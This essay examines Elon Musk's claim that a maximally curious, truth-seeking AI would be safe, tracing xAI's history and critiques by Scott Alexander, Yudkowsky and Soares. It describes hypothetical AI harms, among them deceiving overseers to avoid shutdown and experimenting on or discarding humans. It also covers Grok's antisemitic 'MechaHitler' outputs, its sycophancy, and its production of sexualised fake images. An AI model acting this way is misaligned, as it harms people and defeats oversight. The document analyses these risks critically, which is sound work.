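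xAI was separate from the social network for about two years, until it bought X Corp. in March 2025 in an all-share deal that valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion. SpaceX bought the combined company in February 2026, valuing it at $250 billion. The purchase gave every SpaceX shareholder a stake in xAI, including any who had turned Musk down in 2023.

All eleven founders had left by the end of March 2026, with Nordeen the last to go. In May Musk announced that xAI would no longer exist as a separate company. SpaceX renamed it SpaceXAI in July and SpaceX Super Intelligence in October, after President Trump told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of AI.

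## Would an AI built to understand the universe be safe?

Three months before xAI had a website, Musk described much the same goal to the Fox News host Tucker Carlson. He said he was going to start "TruthGPT", "a maximum truth-seeking AI that tries to understand the nature of the universe", according to Fox News' *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson*. The channel broadcast the remark on 17 April 2023, but a photo caption in Fortune dates the recording to 13 April, and Fox News (2023) was already advertising the interview on the 14th. Musk therefore spoke a day before the FT's article came out and was not responding to it.

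The name TruthGPT grew out of Musk's complaint that ChatGPT was "woke", a danger he called "deadly" in a December 2022 tweet, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. "What we need is TruthGPT", he tweeted on 17 February, almost three weeks before he registered the company. gHacks' *Elon Musk's latest project* reproduces the tweet. He later made the case to Carlson on safety grounds, saying that an AI that cared about understanding the universe "might be the best path to safety" because it would be unlikely to annihilate humans, who are "an interesting part of the universe".

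He repeated this at the launch. On 12 July he called it "the best thing that I can come up with from an AI safety standpoint", according to Dezeen. Two days later, in a second talk on Twitter Spaces, he said it was "probably the safest approach", as Fortune (2023) reported. xAI repeated the claim without "probably" in its summary of that talk, which *Elon Musk Announces xAI* reproduces. The company presented its goal as a safety plan, so it is fair to judge it as one.

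### The curiosity argument

Put together from these talks, the argument has three steps:

1. Developers train an AI to seek the truth about the universe above everything else.
2. Humans are an interesting part of the universe. All the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined are probably less interesting, Musk said.
3. The AI therefore has a reason to keep humans in existence.

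NTD's *Musk Warns AI Could Destroy Civilization, Says Google Co-Founder Seeks ‘Digital God’* reports that Musk gave Carlson the example of chimpanzees, which humans could exterminate but have chosen not to. In July he went further, saying that a maximally curious AI would be "pro-humanity", which suggests that it would treat people well rather than merely spare them.

He preferred this plan to programming morality into an AI, because somebody would have to decide whose morality to use and because he thought a programmed morality could flip into its opposite. Writers on AI call this the Waluigi effect, after Luigi's villainous double in Nintendo's Mario games. The idea is that a model that has learned exactly what good behaviour looks like has also learned what to reverse. He also told Carlson that training an AI to be politically correct, and therefore deceptive, was a "path to AI dystopia".

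### Can developers give an AI one goal?

Three days after the second talk, the blogger Scott Alexander published a detailed reply, *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He liked Musk's reasons for the plan but concluded that it wouldn't work and that it would be bad if it did.

Alexander doubts the first step because of how AIs are trained. Developers reward some of a language model's behaviour and penalise other behaviour, a method known as reinforcement learning. They cannot write a goal into the model directly, and many different goals could produce the behaviour they reward. Alexander imagines an AI that passes every test of curiosity, uncovering lost Mayan cities and sending probes to Neptune's moons. It might really have learned to maximise its knowledge of every atom in the solar system. Once powerful enough, it might destroy the solar system, because an empty one is the easiest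 to know completely.

He acknowledges that every AI company faces this problem, not just xAI, but he expects curiosity to make it harder. Companies can practise on chatbots that follow orders, because customers use them for office work and notice when they go wrong. It is less clear what everyday work a maximally curious AI would do, so its makers would have fewer chances to find mistakes before it became dangerous.

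Curiosity is also hard to define. In reinforcement learning research it usually means a reward for reaching situations new to the system, and a very powerful AI with that goal might keep rearranging the world to see something new. One defender of xAI replied that its researchers were too good to settle for such a crude definition. That may be true, but *maximal curiousity is not useful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a reason why a better definition is difficult. Human curiosity is selective. A child may love dinosaurs and be bored by history homework, and most people would rather hear gossip about their friends than learn how many valence electrons carbon has. To give an AI this kind of curiosity, developers would have to reconcile many people's tastes, turn them into a training objective and check that the AI had adopted it.

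That is the alignment problem again, applied to ideas instead of outcomes. Musk's goal was attractive because it seemed to remove the need to specify human values, but if the safe kind of curiosity depends on those values, most of that need remains.

### More interesting than what?

Suppose xAI could build an AI with the goal Musk intended. In his second step, Musk compares Earth and its people with Mars or bare rock. But an AI able to remake the solar system would have other options. For his argument to hold, humanity would have to be more interesting than anything else the AI could make from the same matter and energy.

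Alexander suggests several things such an AI might prefer to preserving humanity. It might dissect a few thousand people, learn the basic principles and then run simulations, which could take fewer resources than maintaining a human society. It might tire of humans after a thousand years and want to see sentient lizard-people. If it judged interest by a mathematical measure of complexity, it might prefer random noise, which is more complex than humans by some measures. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar point in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their 2025 book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. They write that happy, healthy and free humans are not a particularly efficient way to produce truths.

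Musk's side has two decent answers. One is that matter is plentiful. An AI that wanted material for experiments could take Jupiter apart first, and might run out of experiments to try before using all the available matter. The other comes from Musk's remarks about aliens in the second July talk. He said that he had seen no evidence of them, and that consciousness might therefore be extremely rare. If humanity is the only example of a civilisation within reach, a curious AI would have good reason not to destroy it.

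Alexander expects the AI to scan everyone and then discard the originals. Nobody knows whether a scan could preserve everything worth knowing about a person, so an AI that cared about truth might keep the originals in case it couldn't. This makes the second step of the argument stronger than its critics allow, but it only gives the AI a reason to keep as many people as it needs to study. A few million might be enough, and the AI would then have no need for most of the eight billion people now alive.

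### Survival and welfare

The argument is weakest on how the AI would treat the humans it kept alive. Alexander points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that this curiosity usually harms the flies. Researchers have built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, and put other rats in water to see how long they would struggle before drowning. A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group.

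Musk's own example has the same weakness, because many of the people who have harmed chimpanzees found them very interesting. Humans have not exterminated chimpanzees, but they have cleared the forests where chimpanzees live, hunted them until they became endangered and experimented on them in laboratories for decades.

Human tastes don't offer much reassurance either. *maximal curiousity is not useful* observes that, judging by fiction, people are more curious about conflict than about harmony. Musk came close to admitting this on 12 July, in the same conversation in which he called a curious AI pro-humanity. According to NBC San Diego, he offered a theory that the most likely outcome is the most entertaining one "as seen by a third party, not the participants". A superintelligent AI studying humanity would be such a third party. Musk applied the theory to Taiwan, predicting that things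 would "get hot in the Pacific".

So even if every step holds, the conclusion is only that the AI would keep some humans alive. To call it pro-humanity, Musk must also assume that the AI cares how people's lives go, which is the kind of moral value he did not want to program.

Alexander would rather have AI that follows orders, at least for now. Musk could order such an AI to be maximally curious, and if it started vivisecting people, he could tell it to stop. An AI that was curious from the outset might not listen. But an obedient AI gives great power to whoever commands it. Alexander answers that many people would command many AIs, with governments keeping order roughly as they do today. This is a hope, and competition between a handful of companies doesn't guarantee it.

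### The case for honesty

Musk has a better argument, which does not depend on whether an AI finds people interesting. In the second July talk he cited HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In his reading, HAL was ordered to take the crew to a mysterious monolith without telling them about it, and concluded that it should kill them and deliver their bodies. Musk argued from this that people should not force an AI to lie.

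People overseeing an AI need it to be honest because they depend on what it tells them. They can ask an honest AI what it is planning and why, and correct it if its other goals have gone wrong. If developers reward a model for false but agreeable answers, they risk teaching it to mislead them about more serious things. Yudkowsky and Soares think Musk's plan would be lethal, but they accept that he is complaining about a real problem, since companies work hard to stop their models from offending people and this may bias some answers. Alexander also agrees with Musk about morality, arguing that an AI that permanently adopted the values of San Francisco professionals in 2023 might prevent moral progress of the kind that ended slavery.

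Musk's goal would make an AI well informed but not necessarily honest. Even a fraudster needs accurate information about his victims. An AI that wanted above all to understand the universe would have a motive to deceive anyone likely to switch it off before it had finished.

Musk's answer to the Waluigi effect fails for a similar reason. He said in July that an AI that adheres to reality cannot flip, because physics has no opposite. But an AI could still flip from being willing to report physics accurately to being unwilling. Alexander adds that if goals do flip, an AI trained to be curious should be no safer than one trained to be moral, because it would come to prefer boring moon rocks to interesting humans. He also doubts that the effect is common, since OpenAI had trained ChatGPT hard not to praise Hitler and he had never seen it suddenly start.

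Musk also counts too much as lying. A chatbot that declines to tell a joke about some group may be irritating or unfair, but it hasn't said anything false or deceived anyone.

In 2023 Musk said only that a good outcome was more likely than a bad one. Two years later he still thought AI would "most likely" be good for humanity, and added that he would want to be there to see it even if it weren't (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*).

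### One adviser

xAI did have some outside advice on safety at its launch. Its website listed a single adviser, Dan Hendrycks, as *What does the launch of x.ai mean for AI safety* noted at the time. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. In May 2023 it had published a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which the chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed.

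The centre's newsletter, which Hendrycks edits, had responded to the reports of Musk's plan by warning that another competitor would probably leave AI developers less time for safety. Time reports that Hendrycks then emailed Babuschkin to ask how xAI intended to approach safety, which began his recruitment. He told the magazine that he stood by the warning, but that Musk's resources would make xAI a top-tier company anyway and he would rather be advising it. He said Musk had agreed that "we should not try to win the extinction race".

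Hendrycks took a salary of $1 a year and no shares. VentureBeat's *Doomer advisor joins Musk’s xAI* reported that his centre got more than 90 per cent of its funding through Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. He could therefore criticise xAI without losing much money. But an adviser cannot delay a release, and some people in AI safety worried that his name would make the company look more careful than it was.

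Besides the curiosity argument, xAI offered another approach to safety. In the second July talk, one of the founders compared AI to a rocket, which engineers can hardly make safe if they don't know how it works, and said that xAI would study the inner workings of its models. This is a more promising use of the word "understand" than Musk's, because it refers to people understanding the AI.

### What Grok's conduct shows

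On 8 July 2025 Grok called itself "MechaHitler" on X, praised Hitler and posted antisemitic accusations. Four days earlier Musk had announced that xAI had "improved" it significantly. The company had used the system prompt, a text that the model receives before each user's message, to tell Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were "well substantiated".

Yudkowsky and Soares see this as a public failure of Musk's truth-seeking plan, which they say happened because nobody knows how to engineer exact desires into an AI. They also mention that Grok sometimes answered as if it were Musk, and that xAI eventually had to tell it not to look up what he or the company had said about controversial topics. An AI that seeks the truth should not need to be told that its owner's opinions are a poor source. Musk said that Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated".

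Musk complained that changing the prompt didn't fix problems deeper in the model, and proposed training new versions on data with misleading material removed. His own objection to programmed morality applies to this proposal, because someone has to decide which data are misleading.

The episode is good evidence about xAI's methods, since one reasonable-looking instruction was followed by behaviour that the company neither wanted nor foresaw. It is much weaker evidence about the curiosity argument, because Grok was a chatbot trained to imitate text and satisfy users, and nobody had managed to make it maximally curious. Yudkowsky and Soares also hold that an AI's early training is a poor guide to what it will pursue as a superintelligence. If so, Grok's behaviour, whether polite or offensive, could not show whether Musk is right.

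Grok's failures are better evidence of how carefully xAI worked. After the release of Grok 4 that month, Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote that OpenAI, Google and his own company at least did something to assess safety before a release and document what they found. "xAI does not," he added, according to TechCrunch. Marks works for a competitor. Hendrycks, who was still advising xAI, replied that it had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. But xAI had not published the results, so outsiders could not check them.

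In August 2025 xAI published a risk management framework, setting out what it would measure before releasing a model. For the risk of losing control of an AI, it relied largely on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure will state what it otherwise treats as false. Hendrycks's centre had helped to create MASK, which suggests that his advice had some effect. The choice also suits a company that regards honesty as the way to safety. But the limit was lax, because xAI could release a model as long as it lied in fewer than half of the cases. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called the document a "no good very bad framework" in *AI #132 Part 2*.

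From December 2025, users got Grok to make sexualised fake images of real women, and of children. Fortune (2026) reported that several countries blocked Grok. In January, X limited image-making in Grok's replies to paying subscribers, but left it free in Grok's own app. To prevent this, xAI needed to test an ordinary product for an obvious abuse, which doesn't require a theory of superintelligence. If a company fails to do that, there is little reason to trust it with a harder problem.

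### The goal in 2026

Musk used the phrase again when SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, writing of building "a sentient sun to understand the Universe", according to Fortune. In its prospectus, which ChainCatcher published in translation, SpaceX lists understanding the true nature of the universe among its aims and promises solar-powered, truth-seeking AI.

The AI company's website describes a more modest goal. In September 2026 SpaceXAI's *Understand the Universe* gave the company's mission as building "AI tools that assist researchers" and presented Grok as a companion that gives accurate and helpful answers. Such a tool needs no curiosity of its own. Its safety depends on whether it does what people ask and refuses harmful requests, rather than on whether it finds people interesting. Alexander wanted xAI to start with roughly this approach in 2023.
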